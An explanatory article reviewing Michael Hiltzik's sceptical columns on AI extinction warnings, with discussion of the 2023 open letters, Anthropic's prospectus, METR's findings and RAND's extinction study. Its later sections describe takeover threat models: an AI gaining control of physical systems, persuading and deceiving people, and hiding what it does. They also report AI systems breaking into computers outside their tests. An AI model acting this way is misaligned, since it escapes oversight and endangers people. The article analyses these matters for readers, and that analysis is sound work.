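# Michael Hiltzik's columns on warnings that AI could destroy humanity

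## What did Hiltzik write about AI around the time of the 2023 open letters?

Michael Hiltzik is a business columnist at the Los Angeles Times and a long-standing critic of AI hype, meaning claims about AI's present or future abilities that go beyond the evidence, often made by people who profit from them. In October 2026 he devoted a column to rejecting a new wave of warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Such warnings usually refer to "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Sceptics sometimes dismiss people who think AI may well cause human extinction as "doomers". The dispute reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when researchers and executives signed two open letters about the risk, two months apart. Hiltzik was already a sceptic by then, but he had criticised exaggerated promises more than exaggerated fears.

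Hiltzik has worked for the Los Angeles Times for over forty years, and his business column runs in print twice a week, according to his author page there, *Michael Hiltzik*. He has also been a technology writer and editor, an investigative reporter and a foreign correspondent. In 1999 he and his colleague Chuck Philips won a Pulitzer Prize for a year-long series on corruption in the music business. They exposed a charity drive by the academy behind the Grammys that netted pennies on the dollar, bribes for radio airplay, and dubious detox programmes for celebrities. The Conference Board's *Michael Hiltzik* notes that the head of the Grammys lost the job. His books include *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), about the Xerox laboratory that helped to invent the personal computer, and *Iron Empires* (2020), about railroads and the robber barons, according to his website. He knows technology and financial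 manias, but he comes to AI as a business reporter, and his AI columns rely heavily on the experts he quotes.

### The October 2022 column

Hiltzik laid out much of his thinking about AI in *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, a column published in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was responding to a Tesla event on September 30, where Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, introduced a humanoid robot named Optimus. The robot walked gingerly, waved its arms and held a watering can over some plant boxes. Musk told the crowd that this meant "a future of abundance" and an end to poverty. Hiltzik contrasted these promises with the views of specialists. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called the event "quite the dud" and complained that Musk had never explained what the robot was for.

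Most of the column advises readers on how to avoid being fooled, and Hiltzik took nearly all the advice from other people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had posted a checklist of 18 pitfalls in AI reporting on the day of the Tesla show. One is anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings. Kapoor observed that people say AI is grading homework, but nobody says a telescope is looking at a star. He saw AI as another tool and said some researchers hid the human work behind their systems because investors and the press prefer a breakthrough. He likened the pull of the label "AI" to that of "dot-com" around 2000 and "crypto" in 2022. Hiltzik returned to that comparison the following summer.

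Shneiderman advised journalists to make clear that people program computers to do what they do, and to stop suggesting that computers act on their own initiative. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, warned of a "sleight of hand" in which something with the form of a human product passes for the product itself. Hiltzik explained that a system can produce text that looks like a legal document or a computer program but lacks the facts or specifications that would make the document valid or the program work. That fairly described much machine output in 2022, but it is outdated for software, since AI models now routinely write working programs.

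His best illustration is an older one, about software that grades student essays. Some researchers had reported that the software graded much as humans did, and national newspapers ran the story. Les Perelman of MIT then built Babel, a program that generated nonsense essays, and used it to show that automatic graders could not tell gibberish from cogent writing. Matching human grades on ordinary essays therefore had not shown that the software could judge prose.

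Hiltzik gave catastrophe one sentence, writing that oversimplified accounts of AI's achievements evoke science-fiction futures in which machines take over the world and people end up as "enslaved drones" or have nothing to do but laze around. He then turned immediately to jobs. A 2013 Oxford paper had estimated that computers put 47% of American employment at risk. Hiltzik answered it with Shneiderman's argument that automation destroys some occupations, as the printing press did with scribes, but creates more work than it removes by lowering costs and expanding production.

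Hiltzik relied on Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, when he wrote about human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all mental work. LeCun had written that machines still could not learn how the world works as babies do, and that researchers did not know how to overcome the remaining obstacles. Hiltzik considered it hype to extrapolate from something AI can already do to a future in which those obstacles have magically disappeared.

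Hiltzik ended by writing that "no one knows where AI is heading." He thought Musk's transformed civilisation was theoretically possible, but that nobody could say when or whether it would arrive. That's a sensible position, but he applied it only to the utopia. The same uncertainty applies to bad outcomes, and plenty of people who worry about existential risk would agree with his sentence as it stands.

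### The pause letter and the extinction statement

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter (the "pause letter"). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", as LAist reported, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not pause quickly. Much of the rest was fairly ordinary regulation. Fortune (2023) listed new authorities to track advanced AI and the big data centres behind it, watermarks for AI-generated content, liability rules for harm, and public money for safety research.

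The signatories argued that labs were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In this debate, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

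Kapoor and Narayanan had told reporters to distrust phrases like "digital minds," but the worry doesn't depend on the phrase. Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine, interviewed computer scientists there about the letter. One signatory, Padhraic Smyth, made the case by explaining that researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns from data but lack the tools to establish what it can do once it has learned. Another signatory, Pierre Baldi, doubted that anyone could enforce a pause worldwide and signed to raise awareness.

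Their colleague Sameer Singh did not sign. He thought the real danger was models just clever enough for people to deploy them in critical places, but less reliable than they look, and that the letter contained too little about concrete dangers of that sort. His objection is close to Hiltzik's thinking. One large difference is that Singh took the unreliability of AI as grounds for alarm, even about "catastrophic consequences".

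More than 1,100 people signed early on. EMSNow's reprint, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, lists the best-known signers, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Musk. Musk, whose promises Hiltzik had mocked, was now warning about AI six months after the Optimus show. Press reports soon said he was backing his own ChatGPT competitor, "TruthGPT", which the Los Angeles Times news desk mentioned in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

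That article covered the other document, the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. The one-sentence statement reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Sara Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories.

This time the heads of the leading labs signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had recently left Google to speak freely. Bengio and Russell signed both documents. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. None of the three lab chiefs had backed the pause letter, probably because it would have delayed their work by six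 months. The extinction statement has no deadline, addressee or proposal, so they could sign it and keep training models.

A sceptic can find much to criticize in that vagueness, but it also let people who disagreed completely about remedies agree in public that the problem should be a high priority. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks for governments and industry to address alongside extinction.

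No pause took place. By September the pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Tegmark, who had not expected executives to stop, told The Guardian (2023) that they had kept going because competition locked them into a "race to the bottom". By May 2024, some in the press had begun to doubt AI's abilities instead. OODA Loop's *Will A.I. Ever Live Up to Its Hype* (2024) said the question was no longer whether AI would take over the world but whether it was too stupid and unreliable to be useful.

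### Hiltzik's columns of 2023 and 2024

Hiltzik does not appear to have devoted a column to either the pause letter or the extinction statement. Brian Merchant, the paper's technology columnist, replied to the pause letter instead, arguing that warnings of AI catastrophe help to sell AI by making it seem powerful. Terry Castleman wrote the news report on the extinction statement and quoted Merchant in it. All this ran in the same newspaper within about two months, so it is easy to credit Hiltzik with things Merchant wrote.

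Hiltzik published a column on chatbot hype in July 2023. He compared the excitement over AI with the dot-com and crypto booms, as Kapoor had done in Hiltzik's column the previous autumn, and he mentioned the public's growing fears. One of his sources was probably Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. On July 13, Calo's research group posted a notice, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director Assures AI is Not as Powerful or Threatening as it Seems* (2023), about comments Calo had made in a Los Angeles Times article. The notice doesn't name the reporter, but its date and subject match Hiltzik's column.

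According to the notice, Calo considered chatbots less intelligent and less threatening than they seem, and thought that grand claims about them serve the companies' business models and distract from problems AI has already created. The last point is the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Calo repeated it in an essay for Undark, and Bender had made a similar complaint about the pause letter in April, on Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem* (2023). Because columnists choose whom to quote, Calo's inclusion would suggest that Hiltzik sympathized with his views, but it wouldn't show that Hiltzik shared them.

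The Los Angeles Times used blunter language to advertise an earlier piece, most likely the July one, on the web pages of two later Hiltzik columns. The teaser asked whether AI will make jobs obsolete and "lead to humankind's extinction", and answered "Not on your life." Editors often write these teasers, so the wording is weak evidence of how Hiltzik himself would have put it.

In January 2024, Hiltzik commented on the year of the open letters in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (Hiltzik, 2024). He called 2023 a great year for fans of "techno-hype", when believers felt validated as "excitement and fear" about chatbots reached new heights. He paired fear with excitement as if they were the same thing, but didn't argue for the pairing. The rest of the column is about Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum.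 Every January, Brooks grades the predictions he made in 2018, which had dates attached. Hiltzik had also written about the previous year's scorecard.

Brooks did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect one with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of people, before 2050. He thought large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were good for many things but did not mean that AGI was close. Hiltzik added that Brooks is especially wary of people who leap from current claims to robots taking over the Earth.

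Brooks's authority rested on his good record on self-driving cars. Carmakers and ride-hailing firms had promised them by 2022. Brooks had doubted it, and in 2023 the authorities ordered Cruise, a General Motors company, to take its robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. That record is a good reason to distrust company timetables, but it is a weaker guide to language models, which Brooks had foreseen only as an unnamed "next big thing" due between 2023 and 2027. He also thought another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon, and it has not.

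By September 2024 Hiltzik was writing about the economics of AI. Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, began with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares were down more than 22% since June after a one-day loss of $279 billion in market value. He then cited evidence that AI was disappointing its buyers. One chief executive said an AI tool for summarising company promises was "60% right, 40% wrong". In a British study of 1,020 mammograms, human experts found 18 cancers that the AI system missed, and the system found two that the humans missed. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add only about half a percent to American productivity over ten years. Hiltzik wrote that most of the hype came from AI firms such as OpenAI and from their corporate backers.

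Midway through the column, Hiltzik discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test advanced models for safety and ensure they could not escape human control or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it. Hiltzik conceded that some of the risks "seem unlikely in the foreseeable future", but the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told him that opponents kept dismissing the bill as science fiction when it dealt with how people would use these models in the near future. Hiltzik did not dispute that. His own judgment applied only to some of the risks and only to the foreseeable future, and it is much milder than "Not on your life".

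## Why does he call talk of AI taking over the world a sales pitch?

By August 2025, Hiltzik had dropped his mild tone of 2024 and was treating talk of an AI takeover as part of the advertising for AI. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, he wrote in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* (Hiltzik, 2025) that perceptions of AI's progress towards outsmarting humans, and even threatening them, had come to a "screeching halt" on the day of the release.

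### From a bad launch to a sales pitch

OpenAI had long promised that GPT-5 would far outperform its competitors and start a new revolution, but Hiltzik called it a bust. For years, companies had improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more data with more computing power, and many in the industry hoped that doing enough of this would lead to AGI. Hiltzik took GPT-5 as a sign that more computing power and data no longer brought AGI closer.

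He then argued that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and that talk of AI taking over the world is marketing too. He drew on *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, the linguist he had quoted in 2022. Bender and Hanna discuss doomers and boosters in a single chapter and say that neither makes sense. Pairing the two groups is also central to Hiltzik's case, because both tell the public that the machines are about to become enormously powerful and disagree only about whether that is good.

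The column argues that scaling has stopped producing progress and that "AI" is a salesman's word, but these claims depend on each other less than they seem to. The first is empirical, while the second is about language, and a product with a boastful name can still be dangerous. If progress really had stopped, though, there would have been little basis for talk of takeover except salesmanship, so the first claim matters a lot to his argument.

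Hiltzik's other example was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he found so extravagant that he suspected it was a parody. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within about two years. It has two endings, a "race" in which the AI wipes out humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown". The scenario does read like science fiction, partly because the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be engaging.

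AI 2027 was meant as a serious forecast, not a parody. Its writers gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. Yoshua Bengio recommended it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI employee. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The forecast may be badly mistaken, but they filled it with numbers that anyone could check later, which would be unusual in a parody or an advertisement.

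### How fear could sell software

Brian Merchant, then Hiltzik's colleague at the Los Angeles Times, replied to the pause letter in *Afraid of AI?* (2023). The piece gives the fullest explanation of why a company would frighten people about its own product. Sam Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of what OpenAI was building, and the company's chief scientist had said that its models would one day make it easy to cause great harm. Merchant thought such statements made sense as marketing and saw two benefits in them. The smaller is buzz, since people want to try something that might unravel the world.

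The larger benefit is in selling to businesses. Merchant doubted that OpenAI could survive on $20-a-month chatbot subscriptions. He thought it needed contracts with big companies, which buy automation out of fear of falling behind. He drew on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of factories and offices in the 1970s and 1980s and found that managers bought machines largely because they expected competitors to buy them. If a labour-saving technology seems powerful enough, no manager wants to be without it, whether or not it works. A chief executive who looks shaken by his own software therefore gives buyers a more credible sign of its power than an advertisement could.

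Merchant also argued that people who truly believed their product was that dangerous would not attach it to a search engine that billions can use. Altman answered that early release lets OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low", which Merchant thought amounted to asking for trust.

Merchant was more careful about intentions than his headline suggests. Interviewed a few weeks later by Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, he said he did not know how conscious the strategy was. He described a feedback loop in which an apocalyptic remark gets news coverage and a television appearance, and the attention encourages the next remark. Hendrix countered that social media executives took two decades and many subpoenas to discuss the harm they did, while OpenAI was volunteering its worries. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit for that, but asked why the direst claims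 came just when the company stood to make the most money and had stopped publishing how its models work.

Hiltzik takes his account of how fear sells, and the history behind it, from Merchant, and adds his own claim that the technology had stalled. Merchant's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the managers Noble describes would have bought the machines either way.

Fear of missing out explains why talk of mass automation would sell software, since a manager who thinks rivals will cut their labour costs has a reason to buy. It doesn't explain why extinction warnings would, because a subscription won't help if AI kills everyone. Those warnings work as advertising only if customers hear "this is very powerful" and disregard the rest, as some surely do. But the warnings can also raise expectations that the product then fails to meet. A Financial Times columnist who had been trying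 out a pair of smart glasses remarked that people might wait more patiently for AI's "killer app" if they hadn't heard so often that it could kill them all (reprinted in The Irish Times, 2024).

### People with nothing to sell

The marketing argument fits Altman best. It is weaker for many others who signed the two 2023 documents, because they were academics with no AI product. Hinton had given up his job at Google, which makes a sales motive less likely, and following the pause letter would have delayed the labs' next products.

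A defender can reply that people want things other than money. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how chatbots became a craze, lists Hinton, Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the same table of prominent figures as the heads of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Bareis describes "hypers" as people who exploit uncertainty about the future to win attention, followers and investment, and who don't care whether what they say is true. That description covers the professors, but it also covers nearly anyone with a public opinion about AI, including newspaper columnists. The table also doesn't show that the people in it are indifferent to truth, because Bareis assembled it by tracing who refers to whom, which shows influence.

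In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball offered a different way to fix the argument. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. This is more plausible than a conspiracy of liars, and it explains why some researchers are visibly frightened. But a person who believes a warning isn't making a sales pitch, even if their employer profits from it. Ball is making a different criticism, that the warnings are sincere but wrong.

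That charge needs evidence about AI, because a seller's motive can't settle whether the warning is true. The motive is a good reason not to take the seller's word, so it is sensible to discount whatever Altman says about AI's power. But who benefits from the warning has no bearing on Padhraic Smyth's worry that researchers can't establish what a trained model can do. A company selling AI also has at least as much to gain from assuring customers that its product is safe.

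### Anthropic's warning to its investors

An unusual test of the marketing argument came on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section on risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

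*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that American law requires a company to tell prospective shareholders what could hurt their investment. A company that hides a known risk invites lawsuits if the risk comes true, so its lawyers have good reason to list dangers. Anthropic's list includes unglamorous ones: insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, and customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the company's fight with the Pentagon. It's hard to see such a list as a sales pitch, since it tells buyers why they might lose their money.

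A defender of Hiltzik could reasonably reply that the law requires disclosure but doesn't dictate the phrase "existential risks to humanity", and that buyers of shares are used to skimming lists of risks, so one more horror does the company little harm. The defender could add that the danger also appears in the founders' letter to shareholders, which is plainly a pitch. The founders wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay noted that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risk.

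Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing closely, had nearly the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He thinks the danger is very large, so almost any prospectus would have seemed too calm to him. Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and no such number is among the passages that Nolan or Mowshowitz picked out. If talk of doom helped sell shares, the company would have had good reason to emphasize it in this filing. By Mowshowitz's account, it instead stressed its plan to have AI improve AI, and the prospect of losing to rivals if it failed. That pitch closely matches the fear of missing out that Merchant describes,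 and it works without any mention of extinction.

### Did progress stop in August 2025?

Hiltzik had a point that AI was improving more slowly in the summer of 2025 than the most excited forecasters had expected, but progress had not halted and was still very fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their "AI 2027" scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. On one coding test, they had expected a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

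GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months before GPT-5. They stressed that they were very unsure, because companies don't share these figures. If the guess is right, GPT-5 wasn't trained with much more computing power than GPT-4.5, so people's disappointment with it is weak evidence about what more computing power would have achieved.

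The best evidence on what happened next comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI doing part of the research.

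The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and is based largely on tasks with clear answers. But even the lowest figure means progress was a little faster than before.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had thus claimed less than its evaluators did, which weakens the suspicion a follower of Hiltzik might have about a company that is about to sell shares and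 decides which facts about its achievements outsiders may see.

METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, which matters for Hiltzik's step from GPT-5 to AGI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in research labour. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, the methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then guesses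 ten because good ideas get harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls that figure very uncertain. It is more certain that companies had another way to make progress, and used it, even if scaling alone had stopped producing gains in August 2025.

The forecasters behind "AI 2027" had already moved their dates earlier in April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved them earlier, and sharply, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, and they estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario Hiltzik took for a joke. METR's report was their biggest single reason for the change, so the update isn't independent confirmation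 of it. They also wrote in haste and said the modelling might contain errors. But they have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence came in, which shows that they treat them as forecasts.

METR's tests of publicly available models support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's well-known chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the earlier version, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

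The models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, whose checklist Hiltzik used in 2022, was not surprised. A sceptic could use these failures to make a respectable case, though a narrower one than Hiltzik's, that AI advances quickly where a computer can check the answer and lags elsewhere.

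### The crash

Hiltzik also told readers to prepare for a financial crash. That forecast is a separate matter, because share prices can collapse while a technology keeps improving, as they did after the dot-com boom he likes to cite. By December 2025 the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had also voiced alarm about an AI bubble, and even Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

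As of early December 2026, the crash has not come, and the business looks stronger than it did when he wrote. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had about $131 billion on hand.

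The same filing contains the strongest evidence for pessimism. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it holds. It can pay only if revenue keeps rising steeply for years. If revenue doesn't, Hiltzik could still be right about the crash, but for reasons that have little to do with GPT-5.

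## Why did he reject the extinction warnings of autumn 2026?

The warnings that Hiltzik answered in October 2026 came from inside the AI companies and were blunter than anything in the 2023 letters. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

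Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Merchant (2026) recounts in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that more researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke up. Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for labs and governments to cooperate on the pace of AI development. Franzen (2026) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei also thought AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

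News was also spreading of AI systems that had broken into computers outside their tests. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a column syndicated on October 8, Hiltzik (2026) mentioned these break-ins, the two researchers and a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, then suggested it was time to "get a grip".

Hiltzik argued that forecasts of extinction are prophecies because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. He also argued that the break-ins happened because of choices people made, and he concluded that the danger comes from people rather than machines. He attributed part of the panic to anthropomorphism. His claims about forecasts and the break-ins are largely right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them.

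### Forecasts that nobody can test

Hiltzik got the word "prophecies" from Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, a research organisation. Vermeer complained that experts' extinction predictions look like quantitative forecasts but all involve "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to everyone's death.

This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's number. People in the industry call such a number "p(doom)", for probability of doom. The economics writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making one up when the real question is too complex to hold in mind. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Vermeer has written that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI somewhere between zero and 10% by 2100. Hubinger's figure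 is above that range and covers a period about a seventh as long. When informed people disagree by that much, nobody should treat any one of their numbers as a measurement.

The numbers also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but Shendruk gives Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, apparently merging it with Coxon's "end of the decade". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about conditional warnings turning into dates in this way.

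Davila Montenegro doesn't conclude that forecasting is hopeless, though. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no historical frequency to use, but researchers can still study mechanisms, test components and ask experts for their judgment. A credible forecaster should state the assumptions and which observations would change the forecast. The claims that dangerous abilities will exist by 2030, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that everyone will die each need a separate argument. Some of those claims are testable, even if the last one isn't.

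If Vermeer is right that nobody can test the assumptions that lead to extinction, nobody can test the assumption that things will turn out fine either. Hiltzik nevertheless told his readers flatly that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind". Hardly anyone would disagree if "poised" means "about to, this year", but if it means more than that, he is making a forecast of his own. Vermeer's complaint better supports Hiltzik's line from 2022, that no one knows where AI is heading.

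### What RAND found

Hiltzik's main evidence is a 2025 report by Vermeer and his RAND colleagues, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation didn't qualify. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) called this wargaming, but Vermeer describes something closer to calculating quantities of warheads, ash and survivors.

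The team found that nuclear war was the least likely way for an AI to cause human extinction. It calculated that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

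The last scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles, but factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases in bulk. A few hundred megatons of these, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The AI would have to arrange all that production without international monitors stopping it.

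Hiltzik reports that the RAND team admitted extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. But Vermeer says his team tried to rule them out and couldn't for two of the three scenarios, and he concludes in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. Hiltzik is better supported when he stresses the difficulty. Vermeer thinks that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident, but he doesn't treat that as grounds for ruling them out. Hiltzik also describes the nuclear scenario as the development of nuclear weapons, but the team asked about the use of existing ones.

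He makes most of the point that all three threats require human action. Vermeer's list of what an AI would need puts this in a different light. It would need to:

- have extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- keep going after society had collapsed and there were no people to maintain it.

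According to the list, the AI would have to obtain human help by persuasion and concealment, as many swindlers have done. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

Vermeer's requirement for an objective seems to leave out one of the best-known scenarios. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The AI's only aim is to make paper clips, and people die because it uses everything they live on. Such an AI might adopt killing people as a means, which would arguably satisfy Vermeer's condition, but nobody would have had to give it that objective.

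The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, attacked the study in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It asked why a machine much cleverer than the RAND team would stick to the three methods the team had thought of. Its better objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone before taking control. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, so researchers should estimate how hard it would be to take control.

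The comparison has an obvious weakness, since Germany had an army in the Netherlands and an AI would have to acquire one. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate or hire people. It concedes that all this is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it, which is more or less Vermeer's complaint about prophecies. Still, the comparison shows that RAND's calculations about warheads and survivors answer only part of the question.

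Vermeer himself doesn't argue that the risk is too small to bother with. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about the benefits, and he supports research on AI safety.

### Who was in control at Hugging Face?

The first break-in to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's systems breached it and took information from its database. According to Hiltzik, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would have prevented the hack because it wanted to see what would happen. He attributes other break-ins to managers who left AI systems running unattended.

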